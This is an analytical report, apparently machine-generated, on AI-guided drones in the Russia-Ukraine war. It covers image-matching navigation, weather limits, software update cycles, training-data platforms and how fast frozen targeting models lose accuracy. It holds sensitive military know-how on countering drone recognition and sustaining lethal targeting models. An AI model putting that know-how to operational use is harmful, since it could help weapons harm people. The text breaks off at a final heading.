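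Snow, harvests and bare trees change the view every year, and the war changes it permanently. A map of a front-line town may show streets and roofs that shelling has since turned into rubble. Far behind the front, the ground changes more slowly, and a drone on a long route can miss some matches if it makes others. Makers have to set a confidence threshold for how closely the camera image must resemble the map before the software accepts a match. If the threshold is too strict, the drone drifts over changed ground without finding a match. If it is too loose, the software can match the wrong ploughed field and send the drone off course.

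Russia responds by taking new pictures, and Beskrestnov says its reconnaissance drones photograph Ukrainian territory practically every day. In UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*, the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse says Russia needs terrain images from different times of day and enough optical modules to put in its drones. Updating a map is easier than updating a model, because nobody has to label the pictures or retrain anything. But each drone still flies with the pictures its crew loaded before launch.

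Darkness is a larger problem, since Russia can launch hundreds of these drones in a night. UNN's September report says the system performs noticeably worse at night without extra lighting or special processing. Dolintse counters that modern systems also use thermal cameras. Those help only if the software can match a thermal image to the stored one, but the relative brightness of fields, roads and roofs changes as they warm and cool. According to Fakti.bg's *Flash*, the published information doesn't make clear how accurate the system is in cloud, in poor visibility or over changed terrain.

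Magnetic maps might last longer. Adevărul's *„Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă”* reports that Russia is studying navigation by local irregularities in the Earth's magnetic field. These depend on the geology, so neither snow nor shelling should alter them much. Russia would first have to survey them with magnetometers. The Geran-4 carries a magnetometer, but it only helps the drone hold its heading.

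### Fog, smoke and bright light

Anything that hides the view affects a camera whether or not a pilot is watching. Fog scatters light, so contrast falls steeply with distance. A fog that halves contrast every 100 metres leaves only about 3 per cent of it at 500 metres. Jamming that forces a pilot to lock on from farther away is therefore especially effective in bad weather.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested how detection worsens as fog thickens, by adding ten levels of artificial fog to daytime and night-time video of small drones filmed from the ground. A detector trained only on clear footage lost 96 per cent of its mean average precision (mAP) between clear air and the thickest fog. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, mainly because the detector's scores dropped and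 it missed more drones. In one example frame, it found the drone at the two lightest fog levels, with falling confidence, and missed it at the other eight.

The team then trained a second detector on a mixture of clear and foggy footage. It scored up to 32 points higher in fog, but its score in clear air fell by 9.1 per cent. It also failed in the thickest fog, where little of the drone is visible.

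The shape of this curve is more informative than the exact numbers, because the fog was a rough simulation that thickened towards the centre of each picture regardless of real distances. The drones in the test footage typically measured about 93 pixels, ten times as many as the truck at 500 metres in the earlier example, and many flew against plain sky. A truck on a cluttered road might disappear in thinner fog.

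Bad weather and motion blur do similar damage. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a benchmark by Munir and colleagues in which even the best detector lost up to 51 points in torrential rain and 77 points under strong motion blur. Training on simulated bad weather raised one detector's score by 35 points in severe rain. Reuters watched Ukrainian interceptor pilots abandon their mission on a foggy March night near Kharkiv because they could see nothing through their drones' cameras.

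Smoke scatters light as fog does, but it covers a small area and drifts away. It could help a vehicle whose crew knows an attack is coming, mainly by making the tracker lose its target for a few seconds at the end of the drone's approach. Thermal cameras see through some kinds of smoke better than ordinary cameras do. Bright light is harder to use than smoke. Dolintse considers a laser aimed at the lens the only way to interfere directly with optical navigation, and says that hitting a moving drone's camera is very difficult.

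### New software or new parts

Software can answer some of these measures overnight. Others need parts that the makers have to buy and install.

| Problem | What new software or data can do | What needs new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost control link | Change the drone's fallback; improve tracking after an early lock | Radio on other frequencies, relay drones, optical fibre |
| False commands | Reject commands that fail a check | Usually nothing |
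| Jammed or false satellite signals | Detect contradictions; match images, if the drone has a suitable camera and computer | Better antenna, navigation module |
| Outdated map | Load new pictures | Nothing |
| Fog and rain | Train on degraded pictures, up to a point | Thermal camera, which fog can also impair |
| Darkness | Process night images better | Night or thermal camera |
| Missing footage of the approach | Very little | Optical fibre or a second drone |

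The officer whose unit made Russian drones circle told the Kyiv Independent that the unit's ability to bring down a drone can disappear overnight. The Russians may change a drone's programming or its hardware, but only a programming change can reach existing drones that quickly.

New radio equipment takes much longer. Pilots on both sides have moved their video feeds to higher frequencies, some beyond what the officer's equipment can detect or jam. He once waited ten or eleven months for 12 units of a device that depended on American chips, when he needed about 150. Changing a drone's frequency can therefore protect it for longer than changing its code, because the other side also needs new hardware.

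Russia has begun to fit Shaheds with a satellite antenna that has 32 elements instead of 16. The antenna combines the signals from its elements so that noise from particular directions cancels out. In theory, it can suppress one fewer source of noise than it has elements, so the defender needs more jammers in more places. But Ukraine's military intelligence identified 37 foreign-made electronic components in the Kometa modules, which help Russian drones resist satellite jamming, and said that sanctions were forcing the manufacturer to look for replacements.

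Optical fibre also solves the problem of the missing footage, because the cable carries a clear picture to the pilot until the end. But adding cable to Russia's cheap Molniya drones would reduce their range and warhead size, according to Beskrestnov, whose observation is relayed by the Institute for the Study of War. Kyiv Post adds that the cable can lead enemy troops to the operators. War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, reports that countermeasures against fibre are already in development.

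New versions of navigation systems often change both code and parts. DroneXL's *Vermeer Bets American Strike Drones Are Useless Without a GPS Replacement* (2026) says the Ukrainian company FirePoint went through seven generations of GPS-free navigation in about three years, or one every five months, and that the latest uses a cheap night camera to match images. Dolintse puts the price of an optical navigation module between several thousand dollars and $20,000. A $20,000 module would add more than half to the cost of a Shahed, which CSIS estimates at $35,000, according to Reuters.

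Hardware also limits how much software can improve. CSIS says the range of automatic recognition increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, far enough for a drone to lock on from outside a portable jammer's range. But on the camera in the earlier example, a truck at 1 kilometre covers only four or five pixels, and retraining the model can't add detail the camera didn't capture.

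A drone's makers have to know what went wrong before they can choose a remedy. If the video cuts out 300 metres short of a truck, the drone may have hit the truck, followed a shadow into a ditch or crashed in the fog. Unless another drone filmed what happened, the makers can't tell whether it needed a better model or a better camera.

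## How often do Ukrainian drone makers update their software, and what do they change?

No named Ukrainian drone maker appears to have published a weekly software release schedule, and no official has confirmed one, though commentators often say that makers update every week. Companies and officials have publicly described other kinds of speed, such as how soon a new product reaches the front or how long an update takes to install. There is also no public evidence of weekly retraining for recognition models, the part of the software that camouflage and decoys are meant to fool. Some makers may work that fast without announcing it, since a known schedule would help the Russians time their own changes.

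### Who has said what about speed

The most specific company claim is that updates to The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module take minutes to install, which Litnarovych reported in September 2025 in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. The company did not say how often it finishes a new version. In the same article, the company's chief executive, Azhnyuk, expected most drones at the front to have similar guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026. No published figure shows that this happened. That June, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, still described computer vision on every front-line drone as a goal.

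The technology executive Dmytro Shymkiv said on Hromadske Radio that Ukrainian developers go from version one to version three in days, weeks or months, not years. That range is consistent with anything from weekly releases to one or two a year.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire* quotes Popovych, a Brave1 representative, as saying that ideas reach the battlefield "in a very short time", which the magazine puts at weeks. He was describing the time from an idea to a new product's first combat test, which may involve only a handful of drones. This doesn't show that the maker then changes the product every few weeks.

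Outside observers tend to measure change in months. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). *Ukrainian startups are reinventing electronic warefare to suppress deadly drone attacks* (Electronics360, 2025) gives a figure of six months. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, divides four years of drone development into eight phases, an average of six months each. These estimates cover changes in whole technologies, such as the arrival of fibre-optic drones, so a maker could issue dozens of software versions within one phase.

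The best outside evidence on recognition models comes from CSIS researchers, who interviewed developers. They found that Ukrainian engineers "frequently" retrain these models on new footage, but gave no interval, so it could be weekly or quarterly.

### Radio settings, firmware, tracking and recognition

Much of the confusion comes from the word "software", because a guided drone carries several programs that different people change for different reasons.

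Radio settings are the easiest to change. A technician who knows which channels the Russians are jamming can move the drone to others, if its radio supports them, and one test flight may show whether the change worked. Ukrainian units have the staff for such work. An officer of the 3rd Assault Brigade told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that every battalion or even company in the brigade has its own drone lab, and that his battalion's lab had grown to 120 people. In Ukrinform's *General Hladkov*, the National Guard's chief of staff says that the Guard's workshops improve batteries and control boards, which makes drones more resistant to jamming. Neither source states how often the labs or workshops make changes. The shortest update time on record is for Russian drones. The Ukrainian officer who made them circle until they ran out of fuel said that reprogramming could end the trick overnight.

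Flight-control firmware keeps the drone stable and decides what it does when the link fails. Vyriy, the maker of a popular ten-inch FPV drone, added a cruise control that carries the drone through short interruptions. Its engineers forecast that this would raise mission success by about 20 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media. Both armies also use the Mavic, a Chinese commercial drone, for reconnaissance. In 112.ua's *The communication and EW specialist explained how drones became more 'resilient'*, Beskrestnov says that new firmware lets a jammed Mavic climb to where its operator can recover it, and that some of these drones now last for months. These are single improvements, and nothing published shows how often such firmware changes.

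Tracking software keeps the lock on the object the pilot has chosen. Its developers can do some of their testing without flying, by replaying old combat video through a new version to see whether it still loses a truck that drives into shadow. The claim that updates take minutes to install is about this kind of module.

Recognition models take the most work to update because they need new labelled pictures. The only documented interval close to a week is for Zvook, the acoustic network, whose team needs about that long to collect enough recordings of a new weapon. Camera models probably take longer. Zvook's fixed microphones record continuously, while a drone may film a newly disguised truck for a few seconds from one angle, and a useful collection needs many trucks in different light and at different distances.

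| What changes | Example | What the change needs | Fastest documented pace | Weekly rhythm documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio settings | Move to channels without jamming | Knowledge of what the enemy jams | Overnight, on Russian drones | No |
| Flight-control firmware | Hold course when the link drops | Test flights | Single changes, no interval known | No |
| Tracking software | Keep the lock through shadow | Recorded video, then test flights | Minutes to install, no release interval known | No |
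| Recognition model | Learn a new disguise | Labelled pictures of the disguise | About a week to collect data, for sound | No |

A drone maker could update its software every week and still use the same recognition model for months. Three releases in a row might fix a menu, a battery warning and a tracking fault without making the model any better at recognizing targets under a new camouflage net. Judging how quickly Ukraine responds to camouflage therefore requires knowing when makers last replaced the model and what footage they trained the new one on.

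### Collecting and choosing the footage

Most of the footage passes through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, which puts reports about the enemy on a shared digital map. CSIS says DELTA receives tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. Drone crews send live video through a part of the system called VEZHA, where several people can watch the same stream and log what they see, with a screenshot and the location. Each entry already contains much of what a training label needs.

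Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that software also processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry gave neither a false-alarm rate nor its method of counting, and the figure probably leaves out vehicles that nobody noticed. The system supports analysts on the ground, and its result doesn't carry over to a small model on a drone's cheap chip.

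Someone then has to choose which footage to keep, because most drone video shows nothing of interest. By June 2026, approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries could access 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of combat footage, according to UNITED24 Media. CSIS says software at VEZHA ranks the streams by how much is happening and puts flights over fairly empty fields last.

This ranking suits a commander, who wants to see the fighting, but it can hide footage of the 30 per cent of targets that the software misses, which is more useful for retraining than footage of the 70 per cent it finds. If the software fails to recognise a truck under a new kind of net, it registers the road as empty and the stream drops down the list. The truck then reaches the training set only if a person happens to notice it, or if the Russians lose it in some other way and leave a wreck to photograph.

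### Labelling, and how a change of front can undo it

In 2022 the Avengers team collected video from fixed cameras along Ukraine's main roads, had people label the Russian vehicles, and trained models to follow the columns. Russian forces later withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along highways. CSIS says the road-camera footage and the models trained on it then became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed the same vehicles from other angles and at other sizes and resolutions.

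The labelled collection has since grown to 5 million frames. At 30 seconds per frame, labelling them all would take one person about 42,000 hours, or some 21 years of full-time work. The team cut this work by training models to generate labels that people then correct. These labels help least with a new disguise, because the existing model produces none for a vehicle it fails to detect.

Labelling frames of one new disguise takes much less work. At the same 30 seconds a frame, 2,000 frames take about 17 hours, which a few people can finish in a day. For an urgent fix, finding the frames and agreeing on what they show takes longer than labelling them, since some of the trucks may be decoys.

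Because the models are small, retraining one on a few thousand pictures typically takes only hours. CSIS says that small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, have also been more accurate on drone video than one large model for everything. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own product's camera type, resolution and flight height.

### Finding out whether the fix works

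After retraining a model, developers need to test whether it recognises the new disguise, using pictures it wasn't trained on. A week after a disguise appears, there may be few of those. Suppose the old model finds four in ten of the disguised trucks, and the developers have ten spare photographs for testing. Even if the retraining achieved nothing, the new model has about a one-in-six chance of finding the truck in six or more of them, which would look like progress. With 100 photographs, the chance of finding 60 or more would be close to zero, but the photographs have to show different trucks in different places, because 100 frames from the same video are little better than one.

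Makers also publish accuracy figures that are hard to interpret. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, quotes one company's head as saying that his model gave fewer than 5 per cent false signals during training. The article doesn't say what the 5 per cent is a share of. If the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless objects as targets, a drone that passes 900 sheds and haystacks would flag 45 of them.

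A range test can show that the drone flies and hits its target with the new software. It is a weak test of whether the software can recognise a disguised vehicle unless it includes a vehicle with that disguise, and the published accounts of the Brave1 trial in September mention only a moving light armoured vehicle.

Makers can work on several changes at once, so the interval between releases can be much shorter than the update cycle. If each change takes five weeks from first footage to finished version, and developers start a new one every Monday, they will release an update every week, each addressing what the Russians were doing five weeks earlier.

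### Access to the footage for Ukrainian and allied companies

Drone makers don't own most of this footage and depend on two government platforms for it. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, which the government built with the American software company Palantir, had more than 100 Ukrainian companies by June 2026. It focuses on aerial targets, particularly Shaheds, for companies that build interceptor drones, so the number of companies is little evidence of how many retrain models to find trucks or launchers. The ministry says the images of these aerial targets cover different weather, times of day and sensors.

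Avengers Labs, run by the team behind DELTA, holds the 5 million labelled frames, which show ground targets as well as aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* says the material comes from tens of thousands of combat flights. CSIS had already described vetted developers training models there in early 2025. In March 2026 the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and foreign partners could train on the frames, and on 10 August the ministry said that the first defence companies had signed licences. Applicants have to pass checks on their owners, any business in Russia and sanctions. About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform, according to Fakti.bg.

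Access is free, but companies have to license any software they develop there to the Ukrainian army. They train their models inside a closed system and can't download the footage. This protects the data, but it also makes companies that want to retrain a model depend on the ministry's platform and the data the ministry has put there.

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the defence ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The ministry hasn't said how long the delay is, or whether Ukrainian companies wait as long as foreign ones. If it is a month, a company that retrains every week on this footage alone will still be at least a month behind the front. Companies that work directly with combat units can avoid the delay by using their own recordings.

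Britain was the first foreign country to gain access. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* announced the agreement on 24 August 2026, and a month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The pilot projects announced in August have little to do with targeting models. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect bases from intruders, and another explores low-power AI chips for future drones. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, according to a defence source, Britain was also considering using the data for targeting models.

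The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed, provides for jointly developed models and "joint assurance", meaning that the two governments would check the models together. It is not legally binding, and further arrangements are due within a few months. For now, the partnership may help British companies more than it speeds up Ukrainian updates. The low-power chips are the part most likely to matter at the front, since a better chip would let a drone run a better model.

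### What the A1 centre is supposed to speed up

Ukraine's defence ministry has set up an AI centre, called A1, which it says is meant to turn battlefield experience into working technology faster. The British government announced £500,000 in support for the centre in March 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine adopts AI on battlefield with UK support* (2026). That would buy roughly 1,500 FPV drones with guidance modules, and is enough to pay a team of specialists but not to build much computing capacity.

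Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Defense AI Center “A1”* that the centre's main work is data processing, including common rules for the quality and protection of training data. The centre is also building simulations in which developers can test their products, and infrastructure for deploying AI systems quickly. The ministry plans further centres for drones, long-range strikes and artillery, each of which is to study the battlefield continuously and decide what to develop next.

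If the simulations are good, A1 could help with the step that lacks evidence, because developers could render a truck under a new net at many heights and in different light before enough real photographs exist. But in the Dutch camouflage experiment, the detector trained only on generated pictures did badly on real ones, so a model that succeeds in simulation could still fail on real images. The ministry has published no figures for how long the path takes now or how much A1 has shortened it.

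Other parts of the system are still being built. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has set December 2026 as the date for a "Defence AI Factory", which would coordinate the government, the armed forces and private companies, and for a centre for exchanging defence data.

### Drones already delivered

Once a new software version is finished, a maker can install it on every drone that leaves the factory, but drones already in brigade stores keep the old version until someone connects them to a computer to update them. The table shows the average age, at launch, of the newest footage used to train the model, assuming that a maker needs three weeks to turn footage into a released model and that drones spend five weeks between assembly and launch.

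| How often the maker releases | New version only at the factory | Units update just before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 60 days | 25 days |
| Every four weeks | 70 days | 35 days |

Releasing every week instead of every four weeks makes the model about ten days fresher, while updating the drones just before launch makes it 35 days fresher. In this example, a maker that releases monthly and can easily reach units in the field does better than one that releases weekly but can't.

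Even at five minutes per drone, a single update to all 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's forces received in 2025 would take 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 125 people. The real total is smaller because only some FPV drones carry a guidance module. But the work falls on crews near the front, who have to unpack the drones, power them up, load the file and check that it worked, often in a cellar and between missions.

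Crews also need to receive the update. Many rely on Starlink, and Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone brigade, warned in September 2026 that many strike crews could lose their effectiveness if Ukraine doesn't develop a replacement. A unit that loses its connection can still fly its drones with their current models, and someone can bring it the update on a memory stick. But it might not hear that a new version exists, or why it matters.

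Makers have more work when their module flies on many types of drone. CSIS says that dozens of manufacturers have integrated The Fourth Law's module, and that fitting the ZIR module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because each type needs manual adjustment. This is a one-time adjustment for each type, but later changes to the flight software may still behave differently on heavy and light drones. A new recognition model depends more on the camera than on the airframe, and cameras may also differ between drones.

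Unit workshops also add variety, since a workshop that swaps control boards may produce a drone that its maker never tested. But workshops can do little about the recognition model if the maker has encrypted it, so the soldiers who first notice that a model overlooks a new kind of cover probably have to wait for the maker to fix it.

Old stock matters less when a unit uses its drones quickly. In a sector with heavy fighting, FPV drones may fly within days of delivery, and new ones arrive with newer software. Old versions are more likely to remain in quiet sectors, in reserves, and among long-range drones that crews hold back for a large attack. No public source gives the number of Ukrainian drones with outdated software.

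### How Russia adapts

No public source gives the frequency of Russian software updates either, and most of what outsiders know comes from wreckage and Ukrainian observers. At a briefing in 2026, Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, who works at Ukraine's state institute for testing weapons, and another officer said that Russia had made the Shahed cheaper and more resistant to jamming and had added AI, according to Censor.NET's *AI implementation and booby traps*. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes 2025 as the turning point when Russian AI moved onto the battlefield. That would mean Russia began using such software widely at about the same time as Ukraine, although wreckage reveals much less about when a drone's model last changed than about which parts it had.

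Beskrestnov told 112.ua that Russian units receive a new Mavic the same day they lose one. The replacement can arrive with newer firmware. The Institute for the Study of War says that China in particular has enabled Russia to develop jamming-resistant drones and produce them in larger numbers. This leaves Russia dependent on imports. According to Zaruba's briefing, all Russian air-attack weapons contain foreign components.

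New Russian equipment doesn't always spread quickly. Russian developers turned the cheap Molniya drone into a carrier for smaller drones and tested a fibre-optic version. But a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War that Russian forces there still flew mostly radio-controlled FPV drones because they lacked trained operators. Ukraine faces the same problem whenever a change requires new parts or skills, but not when it only requires software that installs in minutes.

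Russia is also collecting training data. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that systematic battlefield data collection for Russian and Chinese models could cost NATO its technological lead. Without release dates from both sides, outsiders cannot check Brave1's claim that Ukraine adapts faster.

### Two Western suppliers

Updates can be slow when the problem lies in the hardware, as the American company Skydio found. Its X2 reconnaissance drone used fixed radio frequencies because Skydio had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little or no jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2022 Russian jamming cut the drone's connections in Ukraine and damaged the company's reputation there. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they had warned about this weakness. They visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the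 X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

Skydio got feedback from the front about as often as a Ukrainian maker with monthly releases might, but it took about two years to deliver a fix because no software update could make its old radio change frequency. Its engineers kept refining their recognition models. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

Robin Radar, a Dutch maker of drone-detection radars, had an easier problem. After tests in Ukraine, it doubled its radar's detection range with a software update alone, according to *After Ukrainian testing, drone detection radar doubles range with simple software patch*. The doubling is the company's own figure, and the time between the tests and the update isn't public. The radar's hardware had unused capacity, which is seldom true of a $50 module that can barely run its model. A radar also stays in service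 for years, so each update is useful for much longer than it would be on an FPV drone, which usually flies only once.

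## How long does a frozen targeting model stay effective?

Updating a brigade's stored drones is worth the crews' time only if the old model has become noticeably worse. Nobody appears to have published the accuracy of a fielded targeting model over time, so the rate of decline isn't publicly known. The closest measurements come from sound detectors, thermal cameras, antivirus software and guided artillery shells, and they range from a slight loss over 18 months to a nearly total loss in less than a year.

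### How to measure shelf life

A frozen model's shelf life is the time until its performance on current targets falls below a stated minimum. For a model that searches for trucks, performance could mean the share of trucks it detects at the drone's confidence threshold. This has to be measured on the trucks now on the roads, since a frozen model always gets the same score on old test pictures. Shelf life should be counted from the date of the newest training footage, because the opponent may have made changes since then.

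Hits per drone would be a misleading measure of how well the model still works. A drone that overlooks a painted truck flies on and may hit an unpainted one, so hits per drone can hold steady while more and more trucks get through.

The minimum success rate at which a model still counts as effective depends on the alternative. CSIS's interviewees put the success rate of unguided strikes at 10 to 20 per cent, so a unit with nothing better could reasonably use a model until its rate falls to about 20 per cent. A unit that can get fibre-optic drones should set a higher minimum. The definition also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model can keep finding trucks while wrongly flagging more and more buses as targets as the drones move to new areas.

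Malware researchers already measure how their detectors perform over time. *EXE-Bench* (2026) trains Windows malware detectors on the same data, tests them on successive later periods without changing the threshold, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. A detector that is mediocre throughout can get the same score as one that starts well and collapses, so the score alone doesn't show how long a detector stays effective. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that such work needs many reliably dated samples from a long period. Ukraine probably has them in the sightings that drone crews log in DELTA, so it could calculate how long its own models stay effective.

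### Winter and spring at the front

The closest measurement from the war is of models that recognise small drones by sound. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) tested such models on nine-second recordings from portable microphones at the front. All three work for Zvook, whose own model was their main comparison.

| Zvook's model | Winter recordings | Spring recordings |
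|---|---|---|
| Share of drones detected | 94% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were drones | 99% | 82% |
| F1 score (combines the two) | 96 | 69 |

The share of drones the model missed rose from 6 to 40 per cent, but the winter and spring recordings differed in more than season. The winter set included field tests, while all the spring recordings came from combat zones in places new to the model. The drones sounded much the same in both sets, but the background noise was very different. A camera model could likewise fail on an unchanged truck because the road around it has changed.

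The team also found that mixing background noise into the training recordings lowered one model's F1 score on the winter set from 96 to 83 but raised it on the spring set from 60 to 76. A developer who compared the two versions only on winter recordings would have picked the one that did worse in spring. Adding more data of the same kind helped much less than adding noise. With about ten times as many recordings of small drones, the team's best combination of models improved only from 81 to 82 on the spring set.

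### A different camera

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained versions of one detector on different collections of thermal video and tested each version on all the collections. In one collection, two cameras had filmed the same flights. A detector trained on the FLIR camera's pictures scored 45.9 mAP on the InfraTec camera's pictures, against 69.0 for one trained on InfraTec pictures (counting a box as correct at an overlap of 0.25). The InfraTec-trained detector lost only about a point on FLIR pictures, scoring 61.4 against 62.5 for the FLIR-trained one. The cameras also differed in viewpoint and field of view, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

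A drone factory that changes its camera supplier could make a targeting model ineffective in a day, even if the opponent does nothing. On the largest collection, scores ranged from 13 to 75 depending on the training footage, but only from 65 to 76 across seven detector designs trained on the same footage. Even the best versions missed more than 40 per cent of the drones, so a model can be below its minimum acceptable performance on the day it ships.

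A recent competition comes closer to measuring how long camera-based models stay effective. The RWS workshop (2025) provided a million frames of thermal surveillance video, filmed over eight months, in which nobody was trying to hide from the software. It scored detectors on overall accuracy and consistency over time. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 teams entered the final test and that some failures depended on the month.

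### Detectors whose opponents adapt

Malware authors try to avoid detection. *Moirae* (2026) tested detectors trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 on apps from the next five years. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92 per cent in 2017 to 62 per cent in 2021. In *MARD* (2026), another detector, DroidEvolver, found 78 per cent of malicious apps in 2018 and 8 per cent in 2021. In *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to reach its controllers also missed a sharply higher share as the time since their training year increased.

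Decay can also be slow. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of EMBER, a Windows malware detector, fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

The two Android studies report very different F1 scores for the detector DroidEvolver in 2021, 60 in *Moirae* and 14 in *MARD*, so the choice of apps and test procedure can matter as much as the passage of time. Each paper also proposes its own method, which looks better the faster competing detectors decay.

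Performance also does not always decline steadily. *McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and found much lower scores on apps from 2016 onwards, but scores for 2018–2025 were not always worse than those for 2016–2017. Average accuracy can also hide a failure on one type of target. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), regularly retrained classifiers stayed at around 98 per cent accuracy on four malware families, while accuracy on a fifth dropped to 60 per cent in the middle of the year. A targeting model could keep finding trucks after it had stopped finding launchers.

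I wouldn't assume that targeting models on drones decline at the same speed as any of these. An attacker can copy a new trick into a million malicious files with almost no effort, but someone has to paint each truck. Some of the decay also comes from changes in Android itself, not from attackers.

### Before 2025

A detector's score at launch is a poor guide to how long it will stay effective. In an earlier thermal-imaging competition, ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022), the two leading detectors scored 30.5 and 30.6 mAP in January. In September the first scored 29.6 and the second 14.2. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) found that street-camera detectors trained on 2023 images did significantly better on 2023 test images than detectors trained on images from 2019 and 2020.

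The only public time series for a fielded weapon is for Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals and has no recognition model. Its hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, according to a Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells reported by Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times. The data for the later months were incomplete, according to the study. A Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, also describes a fall over several months, to below 10 per cent, before Ukraine's military abandoned the shells.

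Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute reported a much faster decline to the US Congress, from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks. He said a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks, according to the blog Isegoria (2024). If the hit rate fell by the same percentage each week, it halved in under two weeks by his figures and in about two months by the Ukrainian ones. The Ukrainian figures seem more reliable to me because they rest on a count of shells. The Japan Times (2024), reprinting The New York Times, reports that the shells did well at first but lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted.

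### An illustrative model of decay

A simple calculation shows what the decay of a targeting model might depend on. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement. Suppose a model hits 70 per cent of ordinary targets and 30 per cent of those with a new kind of protection, such as an unfamiliar net. At first no target has the protection, but each week a tenth of the unprotected targets gain it. After t weeks the unprotected share is 0.9^t, and the hit rate in per cent is

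70 − 40(1 − 0.9^t)

That gives about 56 per cent after 4 weeks, 41 after 12 and 33 after 26. The model loses four percentage points in the first week but about one in the thirteenth, when most targets already have the protection. If the minimum acceptable level is 50 per cent, the model stays effective for six and a half weeks.

| Unprotected targets that gain protection each week | Hit rate after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks | Weeks until it falls to 50% |
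|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 61% | 54% | 34 |
| 5% | 63% | 52% | 41% | 14 |
| 10% | 56% | 41% | 33% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 46% | 33% | 30% | 3.1 |

Halving the rate at which protection spreads roughly doubles the time the model stays effective. Improving the model's initial performance does much less. At a spread rate of 10 per cent, raising its hit rate on ordinary targets from 70 to 80 per cent adds only two weeks, while raising its hit rate on protected targets from 30 to 45 per cent adds almost nine. If the model hits at least half of the protected targets, it never falls below the floor, however fast the protection spreads. The original model also never falls below the floor if the floor is set at 20 per cent.

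A model's effectiveness also depends on the age of its training footage. In the earlier example of weekly releases, the newest footage was 25 days old at launch if units updated their drones themselves, and 60 days old if only the factory did. With a spread of 10 per cent, the drones would hit 57 per cent of targets in the first case and 46 per cent in the second.

The calculation leaves out that strikes remove unprotected trucks faster than protected ones. Suppose half of a fleet has the protection, and each week the model destroys 7 per cent of the unprotected trucks and 3 per cent of the protected ones. After 12 weeks, unprotected trucks make up only 38 per cent of the surviving fleet, even if nobody protects another truck and no replacements arrive. The opponent may also protect the most valuable targets first, in which case the model's military value falls faster than its hit rate.

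### What shortens and lengthens shelf life

Cheap countermeasures spread faster than expensive ones and can be just as effective. In the Dutch camouflage experiment, foliage, which takes only a soldier's time, lowered the detector's score more than specialised multi-spectral camouflage did. A single jammer can protect everything within its range, which may be one reason Excalibur's hit rate fell so far. Measures that need special materials or trained crews spread more slowly, which gives the model's makers more time to respond.

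A second sensor keeps a frozen model effective for longer if the opponent has to defeat both sensors. Suppose paint that fools the ordinary camera spreads at 10 per cent a week and covers that fool a thermal camera spread at 3 per cent, independently of each other. If the drone attacks whenever either camera detects a target, only vehicles with both kinds of protection are harder to hit. After 12 weeks, 22 per cent of vehicles have both, and the hit rate is 61 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a drone with only the ordinary camera. But the drone also acts on false alarms from either camera. *McNdroid* similarly found that malware detectors combining several kinds of data held up better over the long term.

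Broad training data mainly raises the hit rate on protected targets, where improvement appears to help most according to the calculation. Pictures from other seasons, places and cameras should help more than extra footage of the same roads.

When a pilot chooses the target and the software tracks it, new paint matters little. How long the software stays effective depends more on whether the pilot can lock on before jamming cuts the link. Longer-range jammers or fewer trained pilots could shorten that time.

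### When the countermeasure expires first

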